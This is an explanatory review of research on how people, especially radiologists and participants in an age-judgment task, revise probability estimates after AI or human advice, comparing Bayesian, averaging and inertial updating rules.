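Suppose a doctor whose own estimate is 30% sees an AI advise 80%, and the evidence they share would justify 60% by itself. To avoid counting that evidence twice, the doctor should divide the advised odds of 4 by the shared evidence's odds of 1.5. The doctor should then multiply their own odds by 2.67 instead of 4, which gives a probability of 53%.

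A doctor who ignores the overlap goes to 63%, which is too high. One who allows for the overlap but gives the advice half the weight it should get goes to 41%, which is too low. A doctor who makes both mistakes ends at 46%, closer to the right answer than with either mistake alone, because the two errors partly cancel.

They can't cancel when the overlap reverses the direction in which the doctor should move. Suppose instead that the shared evidence would justify 70% and the AI advises 60%. The AI's other evidence must then count against the disease, so the doctor should drop from 30% to 22%. A doctor who ignores the overlap takes 60% as a sign of disease and rises to 39%. Halving the weight given to the advice reduces this to 34%, which is still a move in the wrong direction.

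This difference explains how good advice can do harm. Someone who only underweights the advice moves in the right direction, but not far enough. If that shift takes them across the threshold for treatment, the full shift would have too, so they only change decisions they should change. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for people who give their own information its full weight. But someone who ignores the overlap between the advice and their own information can be worse off with the advice than without it.

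### The estimated weights

To estimate the weights, Agarwal and colleagues needed answers from the same radiologist about the same patient with and without the AI. The second and third designs supplied 11,420 such pairs from 68 radiologists. To benchmark how much the AI's figure should have changed each answer, they used machine learning to predict the panel's verdict from the AI's figure and the radiologist's unaided probabilities.

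They then compared three versions of Grether's rule. In the first, the radiologist treats the AI's information as independent of their own. The second allows for overlap with the radiologist's view of the same condition, and the third also accounts for what the radiologist and the AI reported about the patient's other conditions. The first version fitted best, with a misfit score of 3.25, compared with 32.22 and 29.27 for the others. The score is lower when a rule's errors are harder to predict. The first version's weights were 0.26 on the AI's information and 0.88 on the radiologist's own.

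With these weights, the doctor who starts at 30% and sees advice of 80% would end at 40% instead of 63%. This is equivalent to giving the advice a weight of 0.21, close to the 0.18 implied by the fall in average distance.

A further test groups the cases by how the update that ignores overlap compares with the correct update. The effects below are changes in distance from the panel's verdict, in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement.

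| Update that ignores overlap | Share of cases | Observed effect of AI | Bayes' rule | Both errors | Underweighting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too large | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 | −1.8 | −14.3 |
| Right direction, too large | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 | +2.3 | −6.0 |

Only the rule with both errors predicts all three signs correctly. It predicts the sizes less accurately, and in the first row the rule with underweighting alone comes closer to the observed effect. The observed effects, weighted by their shares, add up to a loss of about 0.2 points, which is why the AI appeared to make no difference on average.

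The evidence for dependence neglect is fairly consistent, but the amount of underweighting is much less certain. For each of three estimation methods, the next table gives the weight on the AI's information, then the weight on the radiologist's own.

| Overlap that the rule allows for | Main method | Second statistical method | Calibrated unaided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26, 0.88 | 0.26, 0.88 | 0.60, 0.64 |
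| Same condition | 0.25, 1.00 | 0.12, 0.97 | 0.15, 0.90 |
| All conditions | 0.53, 1.02 | −0.01, 0.99 | 1.10, 0.89 |

In the last column, Agarwal and colleagues replaced each unaided probability with the frequency of positive verdicts that it implied for that radiologist. The version without overlap still fits best, but the gap between its two weights shrinks from 0.62 to 0.04, so automation neglect almost disappears. But they didn't calibrate the answers given with the AI, so these weights reflect both how radiologists use the AI and how they use the slider.

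Only the bottom row measures the weight radiologists put on information they didn't already have, and its estimates run from zero to slightly more than full weight. The tests reject that version under all three methods, so none of its estimates deserves much trust. Radiologists moved far less than they would have if they had treated the AI as an independent source and given it full weight, but we are less sure how much of the new information they failed to use.

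The estimates also can't show whether the response is monotone. Agarwal and colleagues required the estimated chance of disease never to fall when the AI's probability or the radiologist's rose, so any rule with positive weights automatically rises with the AI's probability. The restriction also assumes that the AI is aligned with the radiologists, so the benchmark leaves out cases in which a higher AI probability should lower confidence.

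"Automation neglect" does not have to mean distrust of machines. In an age-judgment experiment by Kovach and colleagues, people also gave the AI less weight than their own views, but the researchers point out that studies of human advisers have long found the same tendency.

### Did the radiologists multiply odds or average?

AI figures between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' probabilities, and dependence neglect is one possible explanation. These figures are above the base rate of 14.7%, so someone who treats the AI as independent will take them as evidence of disease. Another possible explanation is that the radiologists moved part of the way towards the AI's figure. This would usually have raised their probabilities too, because most of these figures were above the radiologists' own probabilities, which averaged 23%.

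The two explanations make different predictions when the AI's figure lies between the base rate and the radiologist's own confidence. For example, a radiologist may be 60% confident when the AI advises 30%. If the AI is calibrated, a radiologist with the weights of 0.26 and 0.88 would go up to 64%, because 30% is twice the base rate. A radiologist who moves 18% of the way to the AI's figure would go down to 55%. The paired answers could show which happens more often. Radiologists revised downwards when the AI gave a low probability, so Agarwal and colleagues ruled out another simple rule, in which a radiologist worried about liability reports the higher of the two figures.

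Averaging is a plausible explanation because people often average numerical forecasts. In eight studies with 7,334 participants, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022, *Combining Probability Forecasts*) found that people tended to average the forecasts of several advisers when these were given as numbers. When the advisers used words, people were more likely to "count" the forecasts, which means ending closer to certainty than any single adviser.

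In one example from *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022), two advisers each gave a hypothetical stock a 60% to 69% chance of rising, and most listeners settled on that range. When both advisers called a rise "rather likely", many listeners concluded that it was "quite likely" or even "very likely". The same happened with low forecasts, where two of "rather unlikely" became "quite unlikely" but two of 30% to 39% did not change.

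Whether averaging or counting is correct depends on how much the advisers' evidence overlaps. Switching from numbers to words shouldn't matter in itself, since it doesn't make the advisers more independent. Chicago Booth Review's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds* reports that participants probably didn't think a second verbal forecast contained more new information than a second number. Mislavsky and Gaertig tested several other explanations and found no strong evidence for any of them.

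Strueder and Windschitl note that earlier research often found people insensitive to whether advisers were independent, though mostly with numerical forecasts. The radiologists don't seem to have adjusted for overlap either. But this insensitivity could reflect either of two mistakes, averaging every pair of numbers as if the evidence always overlapped, or multiplying every pair of odds as if it never did.

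Mislavsky and Gaertig's participants combined the views of other people, so the result may not apply to someone combining an AI's view with their own. If it does, a doctor who already thinks a disease is likely may become more confident when an AI calls it "likely" than when the AI gives 65%, even if both mean the same thing.

Another medical experiment, *Belief Updating under AI Advice* (Khanna, 2025), is unlikely to show how far people move towards an advised probability. The registered plan is for 240 to 320 participants at Wuhan University to spread 100% across five possible treatments, see ChatGPT's recommendation, and revise their answers. The trial was due to end in May 2025, but its registry entry dates from January 2025 and lists no data or papers. ChatGPT recommends one or two treatments without giving probabilities, so the trial can't show how people respond to a higher advised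 probability. Its main measure also ignores the direction of each change, so a large shift away from the recommended treatment would count as a large update.

### Dividing cases between radiologists and the AI

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that either the AI alone or a radiologist alone should decide most cases, rather than a radiologist who can see the AI's probability. They compared these three options at each value of that probability, counting $10 for a radiologist's time and nothing for the AI's. They estimated from the radiologists' own recommendations that a false alarm is typically half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

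For airspace opacity, the AI alone should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, and in most of these they should not see the AI's probability. When the AI gives a condition a probability near zero, it does better alone than a radiologist who has its advice. Radiologists do worse with the AI's advice than without it when the probability is intermediate. The division of cases that minimises errors also saves $4.90 of radiologists' time per case, compared with sending every case to a radiologist.

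If radiologists followed Bayes' rule, cases should be divided very differently between them and the AI. The share assigned to a radiologist working with the AI would rise sharply above a cost of $100. Even at $10,000, the AI alone would decide 21% of cases, because a radiologist's input would not change the decision in those cases.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated their recommendation from the accuracy they observed under each arrangement, not from Grether's rule, so it stands even if the radiologists were averaging. It does depend partly on treating the panel's judgment as correct. When they replaced the panel with the average view of the participating radiologists, the share of individual radiologists whom the AI outperformed at ranking cases fell from 78% to between 43% and 48%, though that standard may favour the participants. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would behave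 as they did in the experiment. In practice, a radiologist who knows that the AI refers only the cases that are difficult for it learns something about a case from receiving it, and may judge it differently.

It may also be worth having some radiologists work with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin, which found that radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately gained more from the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit.

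*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) considers more options than showing or hiding the AI's probability. Its method learns from past cases when to involve a person, what form of the AI's output to show, and how to combine the person's answer with the AI's. In three settings, one using recorded interactions between radiologists and an AI, the method did as well as or better than the alternatives tested. This supports the view that people respond differently to different displays, but it weakens the case for keeping radiologists and the AI apart, because a better display might remove some of the harm.

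Software could also combine the two probabilities. In the radiology data, a simple formula that used the unaided radiologist's probability and the AI's had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The radiologist would answer without seeing the AI's probability, and would not have to judge how much the two overlapped. But radiologists might exaggerate their answers if they knew that software would adjust them, and Agarwal and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

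## How do people revise when the AI names an outcome but gives no probability?

In the age-judgment experiment by Kovach and colleagues, people usually did not change their answer when the AI named the outcome they already favoured. When it named the other outcome, they moved towards it on average, and those who had been surest moved furthest. The experiment also tests whether people who start out more confident stay more confident after the same advice, which the chart of shifts in the four online tasks could not show.

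The AI in this experiment was a neural network that gave a probability for every possible age, and the researchers added up the probabilities for ages over 21. If the total was above 50%, the pop-up read "More likely Over 21", and otherwise "More likely Under 21". Participants saw the same words whether the total was 51% or 99%.

The AI was right about 76.3% of the time. Participants' first answers were on the correct side of 50% in 61.8% of rounds and their second answers in 66.2%. Even after seeing the advice, 91% of participants were less accurate than the AI. The median time was four seconds for the first answer and seven for the whole round. Nobody told participants whether they had been right. After dropping 68 rounds in which time ran out, Kovach and colleagues had 60,252 pairs of answers.

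About half of the participants (188 of 377) also received facts about the AI, including its 76% accuracy and how often it was right about people over and under 21. The facts made almost no difference. Both groups left 78.6% of their answers unchanged, and both later estimated the AI's accuracy at about two-thirds.

It isn't entirely clear what the informed group read. According to the article's main text, the pop-up gave the share of people over 21 whom the AI labels "Over 21", about 83%. The screenshot in the appendix instead gives the share of people labeled "Over 21" who really are over 21, 73%. The screenshots also show a $5 bonus where the text has $6, so they may come from an earlier version. If participants saw the 73% figure, they had something close to an advised probability, but it was the same for every face labeled "Over 21".

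### Four regularities

Kovach and colleagues tested four properties of the average response. Own confidence ($h$) and revised confidence ($r$) are both estimates of the chance that the person is over 21.

| Property | Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the advice | Average shift in the recommended direction | 0.070 |
| Monotonicity in own confidence | Slope of revised confidence on own confidence (smaller of the two recommendations) | 0.702 |
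| Larger moves after stronger contradiction | Slope of the shift on the degree of contradiction | 0.263 |
| No movement beyond a threshold | Own confidence at which the average shift reaches zero | 62% after "Over", 31% after "Under" |

The average shift was seven points, but it varied widely with people's initial estimates. People who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less, and then read "Over 21", went from an average of 2.5% to 31.8%. Those who started at 90% or more and read "Under 21" fell from an average of 97.6% to 77.6%. People who started within ten points of 50% moved about eight points on average when the AI contradicted them. Those who started at 90% or more and read "Over 21" changed their answers by less than one point.

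Each extra point of disagreement produced only about a quarter of a point of extra movement, so after the same recommendation, someone who started ten points higher ended at least seven points higher on average. The second and third properties would have conflicted if each extra point of disagreement had produced more than one extra point of movement, because people who started lower would then have ended higher.

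That is monotonicity in a person's own confidence, not in the advised probability, which participants never saw. The experiment does show a coarse version of monotonicity in the advice, since people with the same starting point gave higher answers on average after "Over 21" than after "Under 21". But a doctor who responds sensibly to "disease" and "no disease" might still be less confident after being told 90% than after being told 70%, and an experiment with only two labels can't detect that.

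The four patterns appear in every subgroup that Kovach and colleagues examined, including hard and easy faces, the first and second half of the session, and rounds where the AI was wrong. The thresholds varied more. After "Over 21", people who were less confident in their own judgments stopped revising at 52%, and the more confident ones at 69%. The researchers preregistered their comparison of updating rules but added the tests of the four properties after seeing the patterns in the data, so another experiment would be a better test, particularly of the thresholds.

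### What it means for a participant to pass

Kovach and colleagues also ran the tests separately for each participant. All 377 passed the test of moving towards the advice, 97.3% passed the test of monotonicity in their own confidence, and 99.7% passed the test of moving more when the advice contradicted them more strongly. Only 46.7% showed a clear threshold for both recommendations.

The first three figures are less impressive than they look, because a participant failed a test only if the data showed a statistically significant violation. Someone whose second answers were unrelated to their first would have a slope of zero and would usually pass the monotonicity test. The 32 people who never changed an answer passed all three tests automatically. A straight line can also miss a local reversal. Suppose "Over 21" surprises someone into moving from 5% to 50%, but they move from 30% only to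 40% and leave their answers above 50% unchanged. The line through all their answers will still slope upwards.

Unlike the other test, the threshold test required positive evidence, and more than half of the participants failed it. So the 97.3% and 46.7% figures don't mean that people are twice as good at what one test measures as at what the other measures.

Unchanged answers also affect how to read the averages. People changed their answer in 21.4% of rounds, and the average change over all rounds was 7.8 points, so the changes they did make averaged about 36 points. An average that rises from 2.5% to 31.8% probably combines many people who stayed near zero with others who moved most of the way across the scale. Similarly, the 98.1% of revisions that did not move away from the advice include unchanged answers. Among the answers that changed, about 9% moved away from it.

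### Three rules for advice without a probability

Someone new to an AI doesn't know the likelihood ratio needed to apply Bayes' rule, so economists have proposed rules that use only the meaning of the recommendation. Kovach and colleagues compared two of these rules with a loosened version of Bayes' rule.

The quasi-Bayesian rule is Grether's formula with an added constant for a general lean towards "over 21":

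$$\frac{r}{1-r}=e^{\alpha}\left(\frac{h}{1-h}\right)^{\delta}L^{\beta}.$$

The AI recommended "Over 21" for about 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, so $L$ is 2.75 after an "Over 21" recommendation and 0.25 after "Under 21". The best fit has $\beta=0.51$, $\delta=0.78$ and $\alpha=0.14$.

Ke, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Learning from a Black Box*, proposed the contraction rule for people who don't know how recommendations come about. The person translates each recommendation into one representative probability $\rho$ and moves part of the way there:

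$$r=\varepsilon h+(1-\varepsilon)\rho.$$

A person who trusts the recommendation less puts a higher weight $\varepsilon$ on their own view. Both $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ can differ between recommendations. In the age experiment, the best-fitting values are $\varepsilon=0.70$ and $\rho=85\%$ after "Over 21", and $\varepsilon=0.77$ and $\rho=14\%$ after "Under 21". The order of the advice matters under this rule, unlike under Bayes' rule with independent evidence. With these values, a person who starts at 50% ends at 50% after reading "Over" and then "Under", but at 55% after reading them in the opposite order. Ke and colleagues prove that the rule can produce a bias towards recent advice and reinforce disagreement.

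The weighted inertial rule comes from Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*. They treat a recommendation as a set of permitted probabilities. "More likely Over 21" permits anything from 50% to 100%. The person finds the permitted probability closest to their own and moves part of the way towards it. After "Over 21", this gives

$$r=wh+(1-w)\max(h,\tfrac12),$$

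and after "Under 21" the maximum becomes a minimum. Anyone already on the recommended side stays put. An earlier rule, from Zhao (2022), in *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, also has people adjust just enough to accept a message of the form "A is at least as likely as B". In this experiment, it amounts to setting $w=0$, so everyone the AI contradicts would go to exactly 50%. The best fit is $w=0.44$, which takes them a little over halfway there.

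For a person who starts at 2.5% and reads "Over 21", the quasi-Bayesian rule gives 10%, because multiplying small odds leaves them small. The contraction rule gives $0.70\times2.5\%+0.30\times85\%=27\%$, and the weighted inertial rule gives $0.44\times2.5\%+0.56\times50\%=29\%$. People who started at 2.5% averaged 32% after reading it.

Kovach and colleagues also fitted a flexible version of the inertial rule, which allows the minimum suggested by "Over 21" to be higher than 50%. In the best fit, that minimum is 68%, the maximum suggested by "Under 21" is 41%, and $w=0.59$. The next table compares the predictions with what people did. The observed figure in the middle row is approximate, because it comes from everyone between 40% and 50%.

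| Own confidence and advice | Observed | Quasi-Bayesian | Contraction | Weighted inertial | Flexible inertial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, "Over" | 32% | 10% | 27% | 29% | 29% |
| 45%, "Over" | 53% | 62% | 57% | 48% | 54% |
| 97.6%, "Under" | 78% | 91% | 78% | 71% | 74% |

The quasi-Bayesian rule predicts too little revision from extreme beliefs and too much from middling ones. The advice must multiply a person's odds by 18 to take them from 2.5% to 31.8%, but by only 1.4 to take them from 45% to 53%. No single likelihood ratio can produce both changes, and the rule's exponents don't correct enough of the error. The contraction rule errs differently, predicting that a person at 95% who reads "Over 21" will drop to 92%, whereas people with such beliefs hardly moved.

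Kovach and colleagues scored the rules by completeness. A rule scores 0% if it predicts no better than assuming nobody changes their answer, and 100% if it predicts as well as any rule could using only the person's own confidence and the AI's recommendation. The table also converts the squared errors on held-out data into a typical error in percentage points.

| Rule | Parameters fitted | Completeness | Typical miss |
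|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-Bayesian | 3 | 42.0% | 20.0 |
| Contraction | 4 | 90.9% | 18.3 |
| Weighted inertial | 1 | 91.4% | 18.3 |
| Flexible inertial | 3 | 95.3% | 18.2 |

The weighted inertial rule fits well for a formula with one adjustable number. Two of its three inventors also ran this experiment. But the contraction rule, which others proposed, fits almost as well, so the case against the quasi-Bayesian rule does not depend on the experimenters' own proposal.

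The typical misses are all close together, so a rule can reach 95% completeness without predicting answers almost perfectly. The two columns imply that assuming no change would miss by about 21 points and that the best possible rule would miss by 18. No rule of this kind can predict most of the variation between answers.

The inertial rule also predicts too few unchanged answers. Kovach and colleagues point out that the observed share, 78.6%, lies between the lowest and highest shares the rule could allow, given how accurate the people (55.7%) and the AI (85%) were. But they also report that people's first answers agreed with the AI in 62.5% of rounds. If everyone the AI contradicted moved partway to 50%, about 63% of answers would stay the same, or 66% if we set aside the participants who never changed anything. The rule describes a group's average answer, but people didn't move at all in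 at least two-fifths of the rounds where the AI contradicted them.

No single rule predicted everyone best. In a direct comparison, the flexible inertial rule was the better predictor for 62.3% of participants, and the quasi-Bayesian rule was better for the other 37.7%.

### Beliefs of zero

Under Bayes' rule, a person who gives an outcome a 0% or 100% chance can never change their mind. At 0%, the odds are zero, and zero multiplied by any finite number is still zero. People often moved a long way from extreme beliefs when the AI contradicted them, which Kovach and colleagues count as evidence against the Bayesian account.

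This argument depends on whether people who reported zero meant it. Someone who drags a slider to the end after four seconds may mean "very unlikely", and the payment gave them little reason to be more precise. If their true belief is 5%, reporting zero lowers their chance of the $6 bonus by only a quarter of a percentage point. That is worth 1.5 cents, and only if the computer draws that one answer out of 320. People also know that they sometimes misread a face or slip with the mouse, so few can have meant exactly zero. Kovach and colleagues had to treat a report of zero as 0.5% to fit the quasi-Bayesian rule at all.

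Small corrections like that one don't make the revisions consistent with Bayes' rule if the AI's advice has the same strength for every face. Going from 0.5% to 31.8% takes a likelihood ratio of about 93, and the AI's overall ratio was 2.75. A larger correction might work, because if the people who reported 2.5% really believed about 14.5%, a ratio of 2.75 would take them to 31.8%. They plausibly overstated their certainty, since many first answers were close to 100% even though people were on the wrong side of 50% more than a third of the time. So the large revisions might come from a strange way of using advice or from exaggerated first answers, and the experiment can't separate the two.

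### Why almost any other revision fits Bayes' rule

For beliefs between the extremes, by contrast, Bayes' rule allows almost any revision. The relevant likelihood ratio is how much more often the AI says "Over 21" about older people than about younger ones, among faces that look to the participant just like this one rather than among all faces. Because the participant and the AI have seen the same photograph, this ratio can differ from face to face, and nobody measured what participants believed about it.

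A critic who wants to defend a participant can therefore choose the ratio to suit. For any own confidence $h$ and revised confidence $r$ strictly between 0 and 1, the revision is correct if the ratio is

$$\frac{r/(1-r)}{h/(1-h)}.$$

The ratios of 18 at one starting point and 1.4 at another then no longer contradict each other. The participant may think that an AI will disagree with an obvious first impression only when it has found decisive evidence, such as grey hair in the background of a blurred picture. Kovach and colleagues used a single ratio for their main comparison because they could not test anything without some such restriction.

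Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, prove that any behaviour in such experiments, even what looks like overconfidence or stubbornness, fits standard updating unless we restrict what participants believe about the experiment. Dominiak and colleagues prove a similar result for messages like "A is more likely than B", but they require the starting belief to be a weighted average of the beliefs the person would hold after each possible message, with every weight above zero. Someone who starts at 60% and would rise to 70% after "Over 21" and to 65% after "Under 21" fails this condition, because any such weighted average of 70 and 65 lies between them.

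Even this person could be following Bayes' rule. They might have expected a third message, such as "Definitely under 21", that would have lowered their belief to 10% but never came. In *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, Molavi (2021) uses an imaginary signal of this kind to prove that, when there are finitely many possible outcomes, Bayes' rule restricts the beliefs we observe only if the person starts by giving some outcome zero chance.

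The rule applies again if people know how often each message will appear. Their revised beliefs must then average out to their starting belief, as Molavi explains. The published figures from the age experiment allow a rough test of this. People who started at 2.5% rose to 31.8% after "Over 21". Even if they fell to zero after every "Under 21", their revised beliefs could average 2.5% only if "Over 21" came up in at most 8% of such rounds. For people who started at 97.6% and fell to 77.6% when contradicted, the limit is 11%. Beliefs of 10% or less, or 90% or more, made up at most about 36% of all first answers, or some 21,500. In 3,122 of these cases the AI contradicted a participant who then barely moved, and it also contradicted others who did move. So the AI contradicted at least one in seven of these extreme beliefs, which is too often if people reported honestly and knew how often each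 message would appear.

An experimenter could avoid much of this by controlling where the advice comes from. Shmaya and Yariv note that standard updating becomes testable when the experiment limits what participants can reasonably believe, for instance by generating the information during the session. In the age task, the experimenter could use a random draw for each face to give the recommendation a 76% chance of being true, and tell participants so. The likelihood ratio would then be about 3.2 for every face, whatever the participant had noticed in it.

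### The radiologists' answers again

Kovach and colleagues also reanalyzed data from the radiology experiment, where the AI did give probabilities. They grouped the radiologists' answers by initial confidence and by the AI's figure, then calculated the average revised confidence in each group. When the AI was fairly certain (above 66% or below 33%), radiologists with extreme views moved furthest if the AI contradicted them, and those with intermediate views moved less. The researchers call this evidence suggestive and add that "contradiction" is harder to define when the advice is a number. For example, an AI figure of 70% differs from a radiologist's 95%, but both indicate that the disease is likely.

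The inertial rule also applies to numerical advice. If the AI advises 70%, that is the only probability its advice permits, so the rule becomes a weighted average, $r=wh+(1-w)b$. Revised confidence then rises steadily with the advised probability, and the shift grows with the distance between the AI's figure and the person's own. Under Bayes' rule with independent evidence, the shift in percentage points instead shrinks towards zero as the person's own confidence approaches 0% or 100%. The reanalysis therefore gives some support to the idea that the radiologists were averaging, which the original estimates could not settle.

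The radiologist study is weaker evidence for this pattern than the age experiment. Nearly half of the 68 radiologists with paired answers gave the two answers at least two weeks apart. An unusually extreme first reading tends to be followed by a more moderate one, with or without advice, and this would look like a large move towards an AI that had disagreed. In the age experiment, the two answers were seconds apart, and people with extreme beliefs kept them when the AI agreed, so chance fluctuation can't explain why they revised them when it disagreed.

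## When does stronger advice move people less, or in the wrong direction?

Weak support for an outcome can leave people less confident of it than no support at all, and people often give less weight to advice that is far from their own view. Neither finding shows that confidence falls when an advised probability rises. In the experiments that varied the distance of the advice most finely, more distant advice moved people further, though sometimes each increase in distance added less movement. But these results are averages, which can keep rising even if many people become less confident when the advised probability rises. Much of the evidence also comes from advice that participants believed other people had given.

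### Weak support that lowers confidence

Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman named the weak evidence effect in *When Good Evidence Goes Bad* (2011). In one question, quoted in the online discussion *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, they asked participants how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some participants also read that the Senate had passed a bill with a $250 tax credit for buyers. They gave lower estimates than those who hadn't, although a separate group rated the credit as evidence in favour.

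Another experiment, with 98 participants, took place about a month before the 2010 midterm elections. Some participants read only that elections for the House of Representatives were coming up, while others also read that Colorado's largest newspaper had endorsed a Republican candidate in a close race there (Scharfenberg, *The ''Weak Evidence Effect''*, 2011). The weak evidence effect held with real money at stake (Medical Xpress, *No news is better news*, 2011). Fernbach and colleagues think people concentrate on the weak cause they are given and forget the others. Someone thinking about a $250 credit may not think about petrol prices or better batteries.

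The result compares weak evidence with no evidence, not with stronger evidence. Brown University (2011), where the three psychologists worked, described it as "defying logic", but people can move away from weak support and still be more confident after strong support. To find a failure of monotonicity, an experimenter would have to show that people are less confident after strong support than after weak support.

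*When Negative Evidence Increases Confidence* (McKenzie, Lee and Chen, 2002) reports four experiments in which people heard one side of a dispute and then the other. A case that people judged weakly supportive on its own often made listeners more confident in the opposing side. This was more likely if the opposing case was strong and had come first.

McKenzie and colleagues' explanation is that listeners judge a case against a minimum acceptable strength, which is higher than neutral because they expect each side to present its best evidence. A case below that minimum counts against the side that made it. The minimum changes how strong a case must be before it helps, but a stronger case is still more persuasive than a weaker one.

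### What a source leaves out

The effect can even be rational. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, consider a mathematics teacher whose reference for a university applicant mentions only that he is punctual. The reader learns that he is punctual, but also that the teacher chose not to praise his mathematics. By Bayes' rule, this silence should lower the reader's opinion if

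$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{good at maths})<P(\text{silence}\mid\text{not good at maths}).$$

Suppose the reader puts the chance that the applicant is good at 58%, and thinks the teacher would stay silent about 20% of good students and 40% of other students. The silence halves the odds, so the reader should lower that estimate to 41%. A tutor who hardly knows the applicant might stay silent about 80% of good students and 85% of others, in which case the reader should lower it only to 57%.

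Harris and colleagues tested this with 95 Cardiff students, who rated from 0 to 100 whether the applicant should get a place to study mathematics. When the teacher wrote only that the applicant was punctual and tried to look smart, ratings fell by about half a standard deviation of the individual changes. When the same sentence followed strong praise of his mathematics, ratings rose. When the sentence came from a tutor who met him once a term, ratings didn't change reliably. The difference between teacher and tutor is less certain, because it was significant only on a one-tailed test.

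The students also estimated how likely the teacher or tutor would be to stay silent about a good mathematician and about a poor one. Of the 62 who saw only the weak reference and answered these questions, 58 gave probabilities that met the condition for faint praise to do harm. None of the other four showed the effect. But most of the students who read the tutor's reference also met the condition, and their ratings didn't fall reliably, so the condition is not much help in predicting who will react. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, attribute the effect to what people infer when critical evidence is missing. Fernbach and colleagues rejected a similar explanation for their own results after a further experiment, so this explanation may not cover every case.

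The defence works only if the source chooses what to say. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) models a listener who asks why a speaker with an agenda picked this piece of evidence. In the model, weak evidence backfires only when the listener expects the speaker to have shown the strongest evidence available.

An AI that reports a probability for every patient isn't choosing what to reveal, so its users can't infer anything from what it leaves out. They may still reasonably become less confident if the probability is lower than they expected, but a higher probability would fall short by less. The Bayesian defence therefore justifies some moves away from an AI's figure, but not lower confidence after a higher figure than after a lower one.

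The defence could apply more directly to other kinds of AI tool. If a hospital's software raises an alert only when it calculates a fairly high probability, a doctor can infer from the absence of an alert that the probability was lower. And if a language model gives a 75% chance of disease and supports it with one weak reason, the user may suspect that there are no better ones. The experiments on weak evidence described here used human sources or plain statements of fact, so it is still unclear whether an AI's explanations can backfire in this way.

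Advice from a real algorithm, given as a bare number, seems to cause very little movement in the wrong direction. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) gave 157 British general practitioners (GPs) descriptions of 20 hypothetical patients. For each patient, the GPs estimated how many out of 100 similar people would have colorectal cancer, saw the estimate from QCancer, an established risk calculator, and answered again. They had to retype their answer even if they wanted to keep it. Only nine of the 3,140 second answers were further from the algorithm's figure than the first. If GPs had commonly read a figure slightly above their own as faint support for cancer, far more of them would have moved away from it.

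### When a falling weight reverses the shift

The shift equals the weight on the advice times the distance to it, so more distant advice produces a smaller shift only if the weight falls by a larger factor than the distance grows. If the distance doubles, for example, the weight must fall by more than half.

Suppose a person gives the advice a weight of $0.5-0.6d$, where $d$ is the distance between the advice and their own confidence. Their confidence then shifts by $0.5d-0.6d^2$, which is largest when $d$ is about 0.42. The table shows the results for someone who starts at 30%.

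| Advised probability | Distance | Weight | Shift | Revised confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.076 | 37.6% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.104 | 40.4% |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.084 | 38.4% |

The weight falls at every step, but the revised confidence falls only at the last one. So to find a reversal, we need to know how steeply the weight falls.

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) is the classic study of this question. Israeli students estimated the dates of historical events, saw an estimate as advice, and answered again. In one experiment, with 48 people, a computer chose the advice from 120 real estimates that other people had given for each question. It picked one that was near the student's first answer, far from it or in between. In another experiment, with 76 people, the computer created the advice by moving the student's first answer a fixed number of years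 earlier or later.

Yaniv split each sample in half by how accurate the first answers were. Multiplying the average weights by the average distances gives a rough estimate of how many years people moved their answers.

| Advice and group | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estimates, more accurate half | 8.0 (weight 0.33) | 13.5 (0.27) | 15.9 (0.17) |
| Real estimates, less accurate half | 10.6 (0.44) | 26.6 (0.53) | 46.0 (0.49) |
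| Constructed advice, more accurate half | 5.5 (0.31) | 11.9 (0.28) | 16.6 (0.23) |
| Constructed advice, less accurate half | 6.7 (0.38) | 14.5 (0.34) | 21.7 (0.30) |

In every group, people moved further when the advice was further from their own estimates. The more accurate students came closest to a reversal with the real estimates, where the average distance grew from 50 years for near advice to 94 for far advice. They gave the far advice a weight of 0.17, and with a weight below about 0.14 they would have moved less than they did for the near advice. Their shift therefore still grew, but by proportionally less than the distance. That group had only about two dozen people, so a small reversal can't be ruled out.

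Three distances are too few to show the shape of a curve. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments with 344 people in all. Participants estimated distances between European capitals, the calories in foods or the dates of events in German history. They believed the advice came from earlier participants, but a computer calculated it from their own first answers. The advice differed from the first answer by 5% to 75% in the experiments on distances and calories, and by up to 150% in later ones.

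People gave little weight to advice that was either near their own answer or far from it. When the advice was almost the same as their own answer, people in several of the experiments kept their answer about 80% of the time, but they also became more confident in it. They gave the most weight to advice about 64% away from their own answer, and the weight declined slowly beyond that.

The shift never declined. It rose in roughly a straight line in most of the experiments and clearly flattened only in the sixth, which had 98 participants. If we extend the pooled curve for the weight, the shift would peak when the advice was about 200% away, but no participant saw advice that distant. *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking* (2021), with 80 participants and 15 distances, also found a curved weight and a steadily rising shift.

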